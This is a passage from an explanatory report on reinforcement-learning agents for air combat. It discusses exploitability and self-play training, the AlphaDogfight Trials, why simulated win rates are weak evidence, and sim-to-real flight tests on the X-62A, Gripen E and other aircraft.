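(50 + 80 + 20) / 3 = 50%

of its fights whatever the opponent does. If both sides choose this way, neither can gain by changing its strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that cyclic games often have such a mixed, or random, strategy as their equilibrium. The agent has to pick a tactic at random and then stick to it. Policies trained with PPO or soft actor-critic already randomise, but they do so at every control step, and an aircraft that drew a new tactic 50 times a second would follow none of them.

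### Exploitability

Exploitability is the amount by which the best possible opponent does better against a policy than it would against an equilibrium strategy. In the example, the equilibrium gives each side 50%, so the exploitability is

always charging: 80 − 50 = 30 points

charging half the time, with a quarter for each other tactic: 57.5 − 50 = 7.5 points

one third each: 50 − 50 = 0 points.

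Training against stored past agents can make an agent less exploitable if the opponents are chosen well. In fictitious self-play, the agent learns the best reply to the mixture of all past strategies. This wastes time on opponents that are much too weak or too strong, so the prioritised version picks difficult ones more often. Ranking agents by overall skill, as in the Coliseum, can miss an old agent that has a low rating but still beats the newest one.

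Policy Space Response Oracles (PSRO), which *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) develops further, can compute an equilibrium among the stored policies and then train a new policy to beat it. If the store contains only charging, the best reply is to sidestep. With both in the store, the equilibrium is always to sidestep, and the best reply is to hang back. With all three, the equilibrium is to use each a third of the time. No policy beats this mixture, so the process stops and returns it. A designer who put only the newest policy into an aircraft would lose the mixture's protection, because each stored policy is a single tactic that an opponent could beat.

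Opponents from outside the agent's own history can also add variety. In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the agent raced against its own past versions 75% of the time and otherwise against one of 20 fixed policies. Four of those had learned only to minimise lap time and ignored other racers.

An agent can sometimes learn to play well without training against stored past versions of itself. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether self-play against the current policy alone is enough for top-level play in a strategy game. But an agent that plays better than people may still be easy to exploit.

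In a large game, researchers can't compute the best possible opponent for a policy, so they freeze the policy and train a new agent, called an exploiter, solely to beat it. The exploiter's success gives a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is, since a better exploiter might exist. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this test to agents for a two-player game. The highest-rated agent from league training lost to its exploiter about 94% of the time, but most of the agents trained against other learners were harder to exploit than one trained without them.

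### An evolving pool of opponents

ACE-MAPPO, the method that Li and colleagues published in May 2026, combines a store of opponents with an evolutionary algorithm. The store starts with a rule-based expert program. After every 20 training fights, the method makes five altered copies of the policy by adding random noise to its weights, along with a nudge towards more varied actions. The copies and the current policy each fight ten times. If the best copy scores clearly higher than the current policy, the method moves the policy part of the way towards it:

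new weights = (1 − τ) × current weights + τ × best copy's weights,

where τ shrinks as training goes on. Training also replays the most informative past fights more often, including those of the best copy.

The policy then fights the rule-based program. If it wins more than half of these fights, it joins the store of up to 50 opponents. Each opponent's difficulty is its win rate against the same program, and the agent mostly fights opponents close to a target difficulty. The target rises by 0.01 after each success, up to 0.8.

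The agent's win rate levelled off at about 90% after roughly 1,000 of the 2,500 training fights. Li and colleagues then had the agent fight 1,000 times against each of four agents trained by other methods, and it had a clear advantage over all of them. Without the evolutionary step, the agent learned more slowly at first.

Some of that early speed may come from extra practice. Six policies fight ten times each, which adds 60 fights for every 20 that count as training, or 7,500 over the whole run. The standard methods in the comparison don't have this step.

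Like an Elo rating, the measure of difficulty doesn't show which tactics beat which. Suppose the rule-based program always charges. An agent that sidesteps beats it 80% of the time and is added to the store. An agent that hangs back beats it only 20% of the time and is left out, even though hanging back is the one tactic that beats sidestepping. The sidestepping agent therefore never practises against it. All the rival agents in the final test had also trained against opponents from the same curriculum, so the test shows that ACE-MAPPO made better use of those opponents, but not how exploitable its policy is.

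### Lessons from Go

The early exploiter studies were done outside aviation. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated humanoid robots that had learned by self-play. Their exploiters won reliably with movements that looked random and uncoordinated. Retraining protected a robot against one exploiter, but repeating the attack produced another.

Those robots were not especially skilled, so a stronger policy might have been harder to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested this on KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than any person. Their exploiter won more than 97% of its games against KataGo by leading it into serious blunders, although the exploiter could not beat human amateurs. It also beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts could copy its method.

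*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences for Go programs. Training on examples of the attack stopped the original exploiter completely, but after some more training the exploiter again won at least 91% of its games. Nine rounds of alternating attack and defence produced a program that usually beat every earlier exploiter, but a new exploiter, trained with less than 5% of the program's computing budget, beat it 81% of the time. That exploiter's win rate fell to 4% when the program searched eight times as many positions per move. The third defence, a different type of neural network, also failed.

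Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because a program tends to explore little when its opponent has the same strengths and judges positions the same way. They name PSRO as a promising alternative. The air-combat policies described so far may be worse off than KataGo in one respect, because they turn each observation directly into an action, without a search that could catch a blunder.

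Later work in other games has found similar results. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that defended agents in StarCraft II failed once the attackers retrained. *Learning to Contest* (2026) reports a more encouraging result in a task where agents share a resource and a free-rider tries to take too much. Training against a growing pool of exploiters reduced exploitability to between 1.20 and 1.51, compared with 1.90 to 2.24 after training against one fixed adversary and 6 without protection. Pools of exploiters seem to help, but no defence yet looks reliable against a new attacker trained to beat it.

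No published study appears to have trained an exploiter against a finished air-combat policy to find its weaknesses, but some experiments come close unintentionally. In the hard scenario that Jung and colleagues used to test TART, the opponent was a frozen policy trained by reinforcement learning, and the new agent learned to destroy it in 76.8% of fights. That figure is evidence of how exploitable the opponent was, although Jung and colleagues present it as a measure of the new agent's skill.

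In *A Framework for Adversarial Analysis of Decision Support Systems Prior to Deployment*, Bissey, Gatesman and colleagues (2025) tested a policy by altering one element of what it observed at one moment, then simulating the rest of the game to measure the effect. They aimed for alterations that a faulty sensor could produce. They used a purpose-built strategy game, but the same procedure could show which radar errors do the most damage to an air-combat policy.

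### Opponents from outside the pool

An enemy may fly a different aircraft, carry different missiles and use tactics that no training opponent tried. More self-play does not fix this, because every copy flies under the same simulated rules. Even a policy with zero exploitability is safe only within the game the simulator defines. If an enemy missile reaches 20 kilometres farther than any in the simulator, the game is different and the guarantee no longer applies. Pierron and Lahire list robustness in such asymmetric fights among the field's persistent problems.

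Designers can train an agent against more varied opponents. Sun and Tan's simulator can mix aircraft types in one fight and change them at random between fights, which would vary the opponents' speed, radar and weapons. Their published transfer tests changed the agent's own aircraft and did not measure how it copes with an unfamiliar enemy. The variations must also include the real enemy's equipment, which is partly secret.

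An enemy can also remove options that a policy relies on, for example by jamming the aircraft's radar. *When Actions Disappear* (2026) studied a simpler version of this in poker and other games, where an adversary blocked selected actions of agents trained by self-play. In the poker games, an adversary that chose which actions to block did 2.2 times as much damage as one that blocked at random when the game had 50 states, and 4.8 times as much when it had 5,531. Further training did not restore the agents' performance.

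A real enemy would find it harder to train an exploiter than the Go researchers did, because the researchers could play unlimited games against a frozen copy of the program. Keeping the policy secret therefore helps, but an enemy might capture the software or build an imitation from recorded flights. The Go attack also worked on programs it had never trained against. If hundreds of aircraft carry the same policy, a tactic that beats one is likely to work against the others until someone changes the software.

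## What simulated victories measure

The best-known win by an air-combat agent came on 20 August 2020, at the end of the AlphaDogfight Trials, when an agent built by Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated fights. The score supports a narrower conclusion than the common claim that AI can outfly people, because the simulator's rules favoured the agent's way of fighting and the match was very short.

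### The AlphaDogfight Trials

DARPA held the trials to reduce the risk of a larger programme, Air Combat Evolution, which later flew such agents on real aircraft. The trials offered no prize money. According to DeMay and colleagues, whose laboratory organised the event, DARPA chose eight teams: Aurora Flight Sciences, EpiSci, Georgia Tech Research Institute, Heron Systems, Lockheed Martin, Perspecta Labs, PhysicsAI and SoarTech.

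Work began in September 2019. In November 2019 and January 2020, the teams' agents fought opponents written by APL. The simplest, "Zombie", flew straight and level like a cruise missile, and the most advanced, "AlphaMav0", had learned by self-play. By the January event, the leading agents flew manoeuvres resembling the basic ones taught to fighter pilots. The pandemic then delayed the final and moved it online. The organisers used the extra time to add a round in May 2020, in which the teams' agents fought each other.

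The final event lasted three days. All eight agents fought APL's opponents on the first day and each other on the second. The best four advanced to a knockout round on the third day, with 20 fights per match from neutral starting positions. In the semi-finals, Lockheed Martin beat PhysicsAI 13–2 and Heron beat Aurora 17–2. Heron then beat Lockheed Martin 16–4 in the final match.

Heron's agent then fought a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, call sign "Banger". It won the early fights quickly by firing accurately as the two aircraft first met. In the fifth, the pilot survived the first few passes by manoeuvring hard out of the plane of the fight, but still lost.

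Pope and colleagues report that Lockheed Martin's PHANG-MAN also beat a graduate of the course 5–0, and that it was one of four agents to win such a match. Only the four semi-finalists were invited to play one, so the winners apparently included Aurora's agent, which had just lost 17–2 to Heron's. Since both of these agents beat a pilot, such a win is a poor measure of how good either was. Their wins also suggest that they shared some advantage over the pilot that mattered more than the differences between the agents.

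### What the agents had and the pilot lacked

Every agent had the advantage of receiving exact data on both aircraft 50 times a second, which DeMay and colleagues call unrealistic. Aviation Today (2020) reported that Justin Mock, a weapons-school graduate who co-hosted the broadcast, described the aim of Heron's agent as "superhuman" but added that nobody has perfect information in a real theatre of war. That aim probably depended on the exact data, because the simulated gun worked only within one degree of the direction of the nose, which at 2,000 feet is 35 feet to either side. A sensor that misjudged the opponent's direction by one degree would use up the whole margin.

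The organisers tried to give the pilot equivalent information through a virtual-reality headset that displayed the opponent's distance, heading and closing speed. Pope and colleagues also describe an icon that pointed to the opponent when it was out of view, and a red flash over the whole display when the opponent's gun was on target. A real cockpit gives less help than this, but a person has to find and read each value, whereas a network receives them all at once. The headset produced no g-forces, so the pilot avoided the strain of hard turns but lost the sense of acceleration that pilots use to judge how they are flying.

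Reaction speed also mattered. When two aircraft approach head-on, each at 500 knots, the distance between them falls from 3,000 to 500 feet in a second and a half. An agent makes about 74 decisions in that time, while a person with a quarter-second reaction time can make about six.

The pilot had also trained under rules that forbade the agent's main tactic. The Center for Public Integrity, a US investigative news organisation, reported that Heron's agent flew straight at its opponents while firing and veered away at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision. Pilots in training normally may not face off directly or come within 500 feet of each other. DeMay and colleagues note that Banger used tactics like those taught for the F-16. In the simulator, a near miss carried no penalty, because an aircraft lost only by running out of health or flying too low. Part of the 5–0 score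 therefore reflects a difference in what each side had learned to treat as acceptable.

Finally, every fight was between two identical aircraft armed only with guns, so the match provides no evidence about fights involving missiles or a second enemy. An aircraft that flies straight at an enemy with missiles may come under attack long before its own gun is in range, and a second enemy could shoot at it during the pass.

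### What five wins establish

Even under these rules, five fights are a small sample. If an agent wins each fight independently with probability *p*, it wins all five with probability *p*⁵. The lower end of the usual 95% interval is the value of *p* at which this would happen 2.5% of the time:

*p*⁵ = 0.025, so *p* = 0.478.

The score is compatible with any true win rate from about 48% to 100%. The 16–4 final gives an interval from 56% to 94%, so Heron's agent was very likely better than Lockheed Martin's, but how much better is uncertain.

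The other matches against humans add evidence. If all four agents won 5–0, the human side lost all 20 fights, and the lower end of the interval rises to 83%. This figure averages over four different policies, but luck is an unlikely explanation for the whole result.

The calculation also assumes that the fights were independent, which is doubtful because the pilot could learn between them and the agent could not. Banger lasted longest in the final fight, after changing tactics. Perhaps the pilot was close to finding a way to beat the agent, like the method human players copied to beat Go programs, or perhaps the change only delayed the loss. Twenty more fights would have helped to show which explanation was right.

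More fights with one pilot would still reveal little about other pilots. Suppose that an agent always beats half of all weapons-school graduates and always loses to the other half. If the organisers pick one graduate at random, the agent has a 50% chance of a perfect score, whether the match lasts five fights or 500. To show with 95% confidence that an agent beats at least 90% of such pilots, it would have to beat 29 randomly chosen pilots without a loss, since

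0.9²⁹ = 0.047.

### Why win rates from different papers do not compare

Research papers usually test agents against other programs, which makes large samples easy to collect. Selmonaj and colleagues ran 1,000 fights per condition, and their teams of three won 90%. Heron's agent won 80% of its fights in the final. These figures can't be used to rank the two, because although both simulators model the F-16 with the same open-source flight software, JSBSim, they differ in almost everything else that decides a fight.

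| | AlphaDogfight Trials | Selmonaj and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Gun range | 500 to 3,000 feet | up to 3.5 km (about 11,500 feet) |
| Width of the weapon engagement zone | 2 degrees | 8 degrees |
| Effect on a target in the zone | gradual damage; destroyed in 1 second at 500 feet, 5 seconds at 2,500 feet | 80% chance of destruction in each step of 0.01 seconds |
| Aircraft per side | 1 | 3, 5 or 10 |
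| A win requires | the opponent's health to reach zero, or the opponent to fly below 1,000 feet | the destruction of every enemy aircraft |

If both zones are cones, the Swiss one has about 900 times the volume. The difference in lethality matters even more. Suppose an opponent 2,000 feet away crosses in front of an agent's nose at 20 degrees per second. Under the rules of the trials, the opponent spends 0.1 seconds in the zone and loses 4% of its health. Under the Swiss rules, it spends 0.4 seconds there, or 40 steps, and an agent that fires throughout has a 99.2% chance of destroying it within the first three steps.

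The two simulators therefore reward different skills. In the trials, an agent had to hold its aim for seconds, preferably at close range, whereas in the Swiss simulator the first aircraft to point at the other almost always wins. There is no formula for converting a win rate under one rule into a win rate under the other.

The time limit also affects the result. Selmonaj and colleagues made their test fights ten times as long as their training fights, because larger battles otherwise ended mostly in draws. With the shorter limit, the ten-aircraft teams that won 83% of their fights would have won far fewer.

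The choice of opponents also affects win rates, even within one simulator. Pope and colleagues tested PHANG-MAN's two shooter policies alone against several versions of the full agent. Against the most aggressive versions, the conservative shooter averaged 28 wins in 100 fights and the aggressive shooter 19. Against the most defensive versions, both averaged 22, so a test against only those opponents would have shown no difference between the two policies.

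*ACE* (Greco, 2025), a master's thesis at the Polytechnic University of Milan, identifies this dependence on opponents and the lack of a standard way to evaluate agents as general weaknesses of the field. As a remedy, it offers a shared set of test tasks, which would make new results easier to compare if other groups adopted them.

Most published fights are also symmetric, with the same aircraft and weapons on both sides. This is a sensible way to compare two policies, because any lasting advantage must come from the policies themselves. But a high win rate in even fights does not show how an agent would do against an enemy with a better radar, more aircraft or the first shot, which an air force would also want to know. Pope and colleagues found that their low-level policies' performance was sensitive to the starting positions.

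### Variation between training runs

A win rate usually describes one trained policy. Many things in training vary randomly, from the network's initial weights to the situations the agent meets, so the same method can produce a better or worse policy the next time.

The differences can be large. In Greco's dogfights, two agents took turns learning while fighting each other. In ten test fights after a long training run, one landed an average of 15.0 shots per fight and the other 1.7. The order of training may explain some of this gap, but the learning algorithm does not, because both agents used the same one.

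Greco then repeated the training without giving the agents direct data on the opponent's state. The stronger agent's average fell from 15.0 shots (standard deviation 4.0) to 8.3 (standard deviation 6.6). The missing data are a plausible cause, but each standard deviation describes ten fights by a single trained policy. Greco also used one fixed random seed, the number from which a program generates all its random choices, so the results do not show whether a different seed would have produced the same drop.

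More test fights do not solve this problem. Suppose that policies trained by one method have true win rates that vary around 80% with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The typical error in estimating the method's average is

√(5²/*n* + 1,600/(*n* × *m*)) points,

where *n* is the number of training runs and *m* is the number of test fights for each. The figure of 1,600 is 80 × 20, the variance of a single fight in squared percentage points.

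| Training runs | Fights per run | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.2 points |
| 1 | 10,000 | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 200 | 2.6 points |

Running ten times as many test fights barely reduces the error, while spreading the original 1,000 fights over five training runs halves it. But researchers have a strong incentive to do few training runs, because training takes days or weeks and a test fight takes seconds.

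Selmonaj and colleagues report that teams trained with SPO won 83% of ten-against-ten fights and teams trained with PPO won 80%. Chance could explain this gap, since the win rates of two equally good teams over 1,000 fights each would differ by up to 3.4 points 95% of the time. The SPO teams also led by two points with three aircraft a side and by five points with five, so these particular SPO policies are probably somewhat better. The published win rates don't include any measure of variation between training runs, so it remains unclear whether SPO usually trains better policies.

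Choosing the best of several policies by score also biases the result. Lockheed Martin entered the version of PHANG-MAN that scored highest among 13, with a score of 134 (wins minus losses over 300 fights). An otherwise identical version with one day less training scored 116. If the fights were independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about 20 between two equally good versions. The highest of 13 noisy scores is likely to be partly luck, so 134 probably slightly overstates the chosen agent's strength.

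Even a finished policy may not repeat its results. Pope and colleagues ran identical networks on different types of graphics processor, and the outputs differed by about one part in a million. At 50 decisions a second, these differences grew until the agent lost some fights on one machine that it had won on another. The team then truncated the inputs to six decimal places and the actions to two. Because rounding errors can change the winner, a single recorded fight is weak evidence, and a test on the development computer may not predict how the policy will behave on the aircraft's own computer.

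### Closed simulators and secret data

Other researchers could check for many of these problems if they had the software, but only six of the 22 studies that Pierron and Lahire compare share their code. Eight of the 22 use JSBSim, an open-source flight model, but only two of those eight share their code, so outsiders can often inspect the flight model but not the simulator's weapons, sensors and rewards.

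At least four of the studies use WUKONG, a closed simulator for missile combat. Pierron and Lahire say it models radar lock-on and missile guidance, but note that outsiders cannot validate its assumptions. If an agent had learned to exploit an error in WUKONG's missile model, readers would see only a high win rate. The Swiss team published its code, so anyone can test how much its results depend on the unusually lethal gun.

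Open-source simulators still need data on military sensors, but this data is secret, so they use public figures or guesses instead. Researchers with access to the real values may have much better simulators, but they can't publish enough for others to confirm this.

Governments also withhold results. DeMay and colleagues' public article draws on a fuller report to DARPA that is restricted to official use. When an AI agent later flew a real fighter against a crewed one, officials declined to give its win-loss ratio, citing "national security" (Breaking Defense, 2024). This secrecy is understandable, since an enemy could learn from the failures. It also means the public record contains the results that officials and companies chose to release, which may be better than average.

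### How many fights a rare failure needs

Some failures matter even if they are very rare. Suppose that a policy makes a serious mistake, such as shooting at a friendly aircraft, in a fraction *p* of its fights. The chance that *n* independent fights contain no such mistake is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below 1 in 1,000, a tester needs enough fights for this chance to fall to 5% at *p* = 0.001:

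*n* = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995.

About 3,000 fights without a mistake are therefore needed, or about 4,700 if one mistake occurs. A test of 1,000 fights without a mistake, which is large by the standards of this research, shows only that the mistake rate is below about 1 in 330.

A rate of one mistake in 1,000 fights may be too high. If the US Air Force deploys a thousand autonomous aircraft and each fights once, the chance of at least one mistake is 63%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 fights without a mistake.

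A simulator can run 3,000 fights quickly, whereas one aircraft flying one test fight a day would need more than eight years. But simulated fights are evidence only about failures that the simulator can produce, and they must resemble the fights that the policy will meet in service. An enemy who has found a weakness will deliberately create the situation that triggers it, so a failure that occurs once in 1,000 random fights could then occur in most fights. Retraining also produces a new policy, and strictly speaking the earlier fights without failures are evidence only about the old one.

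### What a win rate leaves out

Some of the most serious failures in air combat, such as hitting a friendly aircraft or mistaking a bystander for an enemy, could not have happened in the AlphaDogfight Trials because each fight involved only one aircraft on each side. DARPA's next round of simulations added a longer-range missile and several aircraft. Dan Javorsek, who managed the programme, said this allowed the team to assess how agents handled "clear avenues of fire", restrictions meant to prevent fratricide, according to The War Zone's *AI-Controlled F-16s Are Now Working As A Team In DARPA’s Virtual Dogfights*.

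A win rate does not count the winning side's losses. Selmonaj and colleagues define a win only as destroying the enemy team, so a team of three that loses two aircraft scores the same as one that loses none. Reporting losses per win, with those caused by friendly fire listed separately, would show the difference.

**Wrong targets.** A simulator in which every aircraft outside the team is hostile cannot measure mistaken identity. Suppose that an agent on patrol meets 1,000 aircraft, of which ten are hostile. It correctly attacks nine of those and mistakes only 1% of the others for enemies. It then attacks

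990 × 0.01 ≈ 10

aircraft that are not hostile, so more than half of its attacks are errors. The same agent could have an excellent record in simulated duels.

**Rules of engagement** are orders about when and against whom a force may use its weapons. If an order forbids firing until an aircraft has crossed a border, an agent that obeys gives up the first shot and will probably win less often. Testers therefore have to count breaches separately from wins, and compare them with the number of times the agent had a reason to break the rule. A policy might complete 1,000 fights without a breach but face only ten situations in which a breach would have helped. With 95% confidence, that record shows only that the breach rate in such situations is below about 26%.

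Developers have begun to test for this kind of compliance. A US defence department update quoted by DefenseScoop (2024) describes new methods to train and test agents on collision avoidance, combat training rules, weapon engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. A commander would learn more from compliance rates, reported with the number of times each rule applied, than from another win over a pilot.

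In the trials, both aircraft started in a fight and neither could gain anything by leaving it, since survival to the time limit counted as a draw. Suppose one agent accepts 100 fights, wins 80 and loses 20. A second agent flies equally well but avoids the 30 least favourable fights, of which it would have won half. It wins 65, loses five and leaves 30 undecided. Its win rate is only 65%, but it destroys 13 aircraft for each one it loses, compared with four for the first agent. Which agent is better depends on the mission, because avoiding those 30 enemies could be a disaster if they were bombers on their way to a city.

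Lockheed Martin's team made a similar argument about the final it had lost, in which its agent, PHANG-MAN, broke off head-on attacks that Heron's agent continued. Pope and colleagues suggested that PHANG-MAN could become a trustworthy wingman for missions in which self-preservation is paramount. The company had an interest in saying so, but a pilot might reasonably prefer PHANG-MAN as a wingman.

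## From simulation to aircraft in flight

A policy that beats pilots in a simulator may do worse in a real aircraft, because a simulator models the aircraft, its sensors and its opponents only approximately. Researchers call this difference the sim-to-real gap. *Learning Environment for the Air Domain (LEAD)* (2023), which describes a training system built at the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, warns that air-combat agents can fail in environments only slightly different from the one they learned in.

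### Where the gap comes from

A flight model usually calculates the forces on an aircraft from tables of measurements. The tables are least reliable for hard turns at low speed, which are common in dogfights, because the airflow over the wing becomes unsteady. Small errors in drag can cause large errors in acceleration, which depends on the difference between thrust and drag. Suppose that in a hard turn the thrust equals 50% of the aircraft's weight and the drag 60%. The aircraft then loses about 1 metre per second of speed every second. If the real drag is 5% higher than the modelled drag, it loses about 1.3 metres per second every second, so it slows 30% faster than it did in the simulation where the policy was trained.

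In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) flight-tested a safety system on the X-62A, the US Air Force Test Pilot School's modified F-16. They used a deliberately simple model that treats the aircraft as a point, ignores wind and assumes that the nose always points along the flight path. When the pilot pulled hard against a limit of 4 g, the measured load exceeded the limit by a fraction of a g, because the real controls respond in a more complicated way than the model assumes. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly, and the model did not include changes in speed. A policy trained on such a model would encounter the same differences in flight.

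Delay is another source of error. In a simulator, the agent can receive fresh data at every step, but on an aircraft, a sensor has to take a reading, computers have to process it, and actuators have to move the control surfaces. If this takes 0.2 seconds, an opponent crossing the nose at 20 degrees per second moves 4 degrees, twice the width of the AlphaDogfight weapon cone. Delay can also make an aircraft oscillate. An agent that commands a roll and observes no response for ten steps may keep increasing the command, then have to reverse it when the aircraft rolls too far.

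Simulated sensor errors are often random, so a policy with memory can average some of them out, but real errors can be constant. If a sensor pod is mounted half a degree out of line, every reading is off by that same angle. At 2,000 feet the resulting error is 17 feet, half the aiming error allowed for the AlphaDogfight gun.

Simulators model other aircraft imperfectly. Many omit the turbulent air that an aircraft leaves behind it, which a pursuer may fly through. Human opponents also fly differently from the copies of itself that an agent fought in self-play.

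### Domain randomisation

Measuring all these quantities exactly would be slow, and some of them change from day to day. Domain randomisation avoids the need for exact values by varying the simulator during training. At the start of each fight, the software draws a new set of physical parameters, ξ, from ranges that the designers consider plausible. It might multiply the drag by a number between 0.9 and 1.1, choose a delay of up to 0.2 seconds, and tilt a sensor by up to half a degree. Training then looks for the policy π with the highest return averaged over all these simulators:

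maximise over π: the average over ξ of *G*(π, ξ).

This can change which tactic is best. The table gives invented win rates for two ways of turning towards an opponent.

| | Drag as modelled | Drag higher than modelled | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight turn | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Wider turn | 75% | 70% | 72.5% |

A policy trained only with the modelled drag learns the tight turn. If training uses both levels of drag equally often, the policy learns the wider turn. The wider turn does 15 percentage points worse than the tight one if the original model was right, and 40 points better if it was wrong.

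A policy with memory can avoid part of this loss. If the aircraft slows faster than usual in its first turn, a recurrent network can store that information and choose wider turns for the rest of the fight. Training rewards the network for flying as if it had estimated the drag, even though it never receives the value as an input.

Choosing the range for each randomised parameter takes judgement. The real aircraft may fall outside ranges that are too narrow, while ranges that are too wide make the policy more cautious than the real aircraft requires. Randomisation also cannot prepare a policy for effects the simulator does not model, which may include turbulent wakes.

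Sun and Tan used a closely related method, training a policy on five types of fighter. It outperformed a policy trained on the F-16 alone, which is encouraging, but they tested both policies in the same simulator they had used for training.

### The X-62A dogfights

DARPA had planned to try its agents on small aircraft before putting them in a full-size fighter. The X-62A let the Air Combat Evolution programme skip that phase, which its manager, Ryan Hefron, said saved a year or more. According to DARPA (2023), agents from EpiSci, PhysicsAI, Shield AI and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory flew the aircraft in December 2022, with a safety pilot aboard. They manoeuvred against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons. DefenseScoop reported Hefron as saying that there were no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

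Hefron said the agents had consistently beaten human pilots in simulations that had no rule against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The team added structural limits before the agents flew. Some of the simulated victories may therefore have depended on turns that would have damaged a real F-16.

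In September 2023, the X-62A fought crewed F-16s over Edwards Air Force Base in California. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) gives the official account. The team began with defensive manoeuvres before moving on to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Across 21 test flights, the team made over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software. Safety pilots could disconnect the AI agent at any time, but never had to during the dogfights.

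Air & Space Forces Magazine instead reports that the 21 flights came before the dogfights and that the aircraft flew at Mach 2. The order affects what the figure of 21 covers, and Kohler's wording is safer to rely on because it comes from the base that ran the tests. Mach 2 is probably a misunderstanding. It is about the F-16's top speed, at which the aircraft cannot turn tightly, while 1,200 miles per hour is a likely closing speed for two aircraft each flying at 600.

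At that closing speed, aircraft 2,000 feet apart are 1.1 seconds from a collision. This is still far more cautious than the AlphaDogfight Trials, where Heron's agent sometimes passed within 100 feet. Under the trials' damage rule, a head-on pass at 1,200 miles per hour with the gun on target would remove 71% of an opponent's health if it continued to 500 feet, but only 11% if the aircraft broke off at 2,000 feet. The tactic that beat the pilot in the simulator was therefore of very little use in flight, and a win in one setting would be poor evidence about the other.

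Officials classified the outcomes of the dogfights and published no figures for how often the aircraft's automatic safety system took over from the agent. Those figures matter for the claim that pilots never had to intervene, because a pilot has no need to disconnect the agent if the automatic system has already done so.

Even if nobody intervened in any of the 21 flights, that would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 13% of such flights would need an intervention, by the same calculation as for simulated fights. Testers could load a new agent from a laptop beside the aircraft, and sometimes loaded one after take-off. The software changed by an average of nearly 5,000 lines per flight, so the early flights are weak evidence about the later versions.

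### Flights in 2025 and 2026

Later tests moved to missile combat, real sensors and ordinary production aircraft. The table lists the main tests by flight date, or by announcement date where the flight date is not public.

| Date | Aircraft and software | Aboard | Opponent or target |
|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2025 | Gripen E with Helsing's Centaur | safety pilot | crewed Gripen D on the third flight |
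| December 2025 | two BQM-177A drones with Shield AI's Hivemind | nobody | two simulated aircraft |
| April 2026 | X-62A with a Lockheed Martin agent | safety pilots are standard on this aircraft | crewed T-38 trainer |
| July 2026 (announced) | F-16 with the VENOM kit | pilot | unclear |
| October 2026 | two FQ-44A with Hivemind | nobody | unclear |
| November 2026 (announced) | Gripen E with Saab's own agents | unclear | unclear |

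Centaur, an AI system developed by the German company Helsing, has flown the Gripen E, a Swedish fighter built by Saab. According to Saab's release, *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (Joint Forces News, 2025), the aircraft gave control to Centaur, which flew complex manoeuvres beyond visual range and told the pilot when to fire. Breaking Defense quotes a Saab statement that the opponent on the third flight was a real Gripen D and that Centaur received sensor data on the Gripen D's position. A safety pilot stood by throughout, according to Airframer's *Centaur AI guides Gripen E through autonomous Baltic combat* (2025).

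Accounts differ on how much of this happened in the air. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* reports that the first two tests took place "via a simulator" and that on the third a pilot followed Centaur's commands. Saab's release describes three flights in which the agent had control. The accounts probably differ because the first two flights used simulated opponents. Saab's account of who had control is probably more reliable, since it operated the aircraft. The three flights, all within a week, showed that the agent could control a fighter in such a scenario, but they could hardly show how often it would win.

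In November 2026, Saab announced that its own agents had flown the Gripen E in BVR scenarios. Halldale's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* (2026) reports that the agents trained for millions of simulated flight hours and that real flight had "validated" the capability. The announcement did not give the number of flights, the opponent or the results, so it is impossible to tell what the trials validated beyond the agents' ability to fly the aircraft. Saab's agents use several AI techniques, so the flights may be weaker evidence for reinforcement learning than the training figure suggests.

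The VENOM project's F-16s matter mainly because they are standard aircraft. There is only one X-62A, which limits how many agents anyone can test. DARPA describes a kit that automates an ordinary F-16's flight controls and sensors without changing its core software. The pilot turns the agent on and off with a switch. DARPA released no results of fights from VENOM's first flights, which tested the aircraft and its connections as much as the agent. The AIR programme will use these F-16s to test its missile-combat agents.

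Lockheed Martin has tested two further skills on the X-62A. In February 2026 the company announced that students at the Test Pilot School had flown missile-evasion agents through more than 100 test points. It said the flights showed "robust sim-to-real transfer", as quoted in The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026). A test point is a planned manoeuvre or measurement, so the number of test points indicates how much the team tested. A comparison between simulated and real results would strengthen the claim of robust transfer.

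The infrared intercepts provide better evidence about the gap because the agent used real data on its target, whereas earlier agents on the X-62A had received simulated data. An infrared pod tracked a live T-38 and passed the data to the agent, which steered the X-62A into a position to attack. The flights took place in April, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026), and Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) announced the 27 intercepts in August.

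Lockheed Martin does not mention how many attempts failed or whether the T-38 tried to escape. Flying to a position near a cooperative aircraft is much easier than fighting one that turns, jams and shoots. But the tests showed that a policy could work with the errors and delays of a military sensor in flight, which tests with simulated targets cannot show. The next upgrade will add a radar to the X-62A.

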